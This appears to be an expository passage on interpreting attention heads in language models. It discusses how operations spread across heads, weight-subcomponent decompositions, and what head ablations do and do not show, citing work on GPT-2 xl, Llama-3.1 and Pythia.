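Sometimes a name fits a head but fits many others equally well. In GPT-2 xl, 60 heads promote capitals, so calling one of them "the capital head" would be misleading, even if it does map countries to capitals. Elhelo and Geva found that the scores for a relation typically vary over many heads, rather than being high for a few and near zero for the rest.

Llama-3.1's architecture encourages such duplication. Heads in the same group share the weights that produce keys and values, so they read the same information from a token, but each has its own query and output weights. These heads often match the same relations, but one may promote words that another suppresses. If two such heads attend equally to "France", their effects on "Paris" may partly cancel, and neither head's name would show this.

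An operation can also exist only in the sum of several heads. In this invented example, two heads attend to "France":

| Output token | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Rome | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| London | −6 | 6 | 0 |

Head A's top output might be "Rome" and head B's "London", while their combined top output is "Paris", the correct capital. An explainer that read only each head's top output would miss "Paris".

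*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) proposes that real models often spread an operation over several heads and have several operations in each head. In its experiments, about 25% of the small units trained to account for a model's attention were spread over several heads. Some operations, such as continuing a repeated sequence, are still carried out mostly by a single head. It is an open question why some operations stay in one head while others spread.

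### Splitting the weights without regard to heads

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues look for parts that need not fit inside a head. They used a small model with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. They treat the query weights of all six heads in a layer as a single matrix, and do the same for the keys, values and outputs. Each matrix then becomes a sum of simple parts, called subcomponents:

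W ≈ u₁ v₁ᵀ + u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

W multiplies a vector on its right, so each subcomponent reads along its v and writes along its u. A pair of singular vectors also has one reading direction and one writing direction, but the directions of different subcomponents need not be at right angles, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. The subcomponents are found by training, based on their effect on the model's predictions.

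A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 to 1. Removing the unnecessary ones, fully or partly and in any combination, should not change the predictions. Training tests both random removals and the most harmful ones a search can find, while a penalty keeps the number of necessary subcomponents low. Allowing any combination matters when two subcomponents cancel out. If one raises the score for "Paris" by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score, so the method has to count both as necessary. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use across the model, and an average of 205 were necessary at each token.

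Bushnaq and colleagues study three attention behaviours in layer 1, the second of four layers, including attention to the previous token. By the usual standard, head 1 is the layer's previous-token head, because about 60% of its attention goes to that token. But one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on nearly every token, produce this behaviour in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

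The same query subcomponent also helps heads attend to punctuation, line breaks and other text boundaries, by pairing with a different key subcomponent that is necessary at only 16% of tokens. Head 1 also does this, so "previous-token head" is a correct but incomplete name for it. The heads attend over different distances, with head 4 attending to boundaries much further back than head 2 does.

The remaining behaviour, which links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it" or "there", is more local, occurring mostly in head 3 and partly in head 5. The link is rather crude, because a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

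To test whether subcomponents are easy to interpret, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was necessary and one on which it was not. The model had to find the odd one out, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. When the researchers ignored very low estimates of necessity, subcomponents scored about as well as the features of some established methods. The test measures how much the texts have in common, not whether a description of them is correct. Some automatic descriptions left out the main point. For example, two query subcomponents are active just after the first token of a text, but their descriptions did not include position.

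The split is also only partly faithful to the model. The researchers searched for harmful ways to remove the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, and the predictions had almost nothing in common with the originals. The researchers argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but with a divergence of 25, some of the removed parts clearly mattered in combination.

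A case study shows how easily a short explanation can seem complete when it isn't. For the text "The princess lost", six subcomponents were enough for the model to predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model. But a search for harmful removals among the other subcomponents found some that lowered the probability to below 0.0005. An explanation that took such removals into account needed 150 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" still fell to 0.443.

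### Heads or smaller units

Heads are a more practical unit to list than subcomponents of the weights. The architecture fixes them, so everyone who studies Llama-3.1 8B has the same 1,024 heads, and MAPS can build the heads' tables without training anything. Splitting the weights into subcomponents requires a separate training run, and the result depends on choices such as the size of the penalties. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for a model about a hundredth the size of Pythia 6.9B.

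Some ablations also suggest that sets of heads can be quite specialised. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 45 heads reduced accuracy on capitals from 0.97 to 0.00, while accuracy on the control task stayed at 1.00. Other sets are less specialised. In GPT-2 xl, removing 99 heads for the relation between a thing and its kind, such as "tiger" and "animal", reduced accuracy on that relation from 0.71 to 0.32 and on the control task from 0.71 to 0.41. As Kadem and Zheng point out, removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them, so the damage shows that the head matters but not which of its functions matters.

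The choice of control tasks may make the heads look more specialised than they are. Elhelo and Geva limited how many of the removed heads a control relation could share, which excluded the tasks where removing those heads was most likely to reduce performance. Three of the ten relations in GPT-2 xl had no control task.

Smaller units can explain why a head behaves differently in different texts, as the two key subcomponents do for head 1. But there are many more of them to name. Layer 1 of the small model has six heads and 386 attention subcomponents in use. The 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents alone can form 720 pairs, and most of what there is to interpret is in these pairs.

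For many purposes, it may be enough to keep the head as the unit and give it several names, each with a condition. In the entry for head 8.11, researchers could write that the head copies names when it attends to them, and include its live scores on different prompts. The entry for the successor head in Pythia 1.4B could list sequences and acronyms separately, with each one's share of the benefit. To capture operations that exist only in the sum of several heads, researchers would have to describe those heads together.
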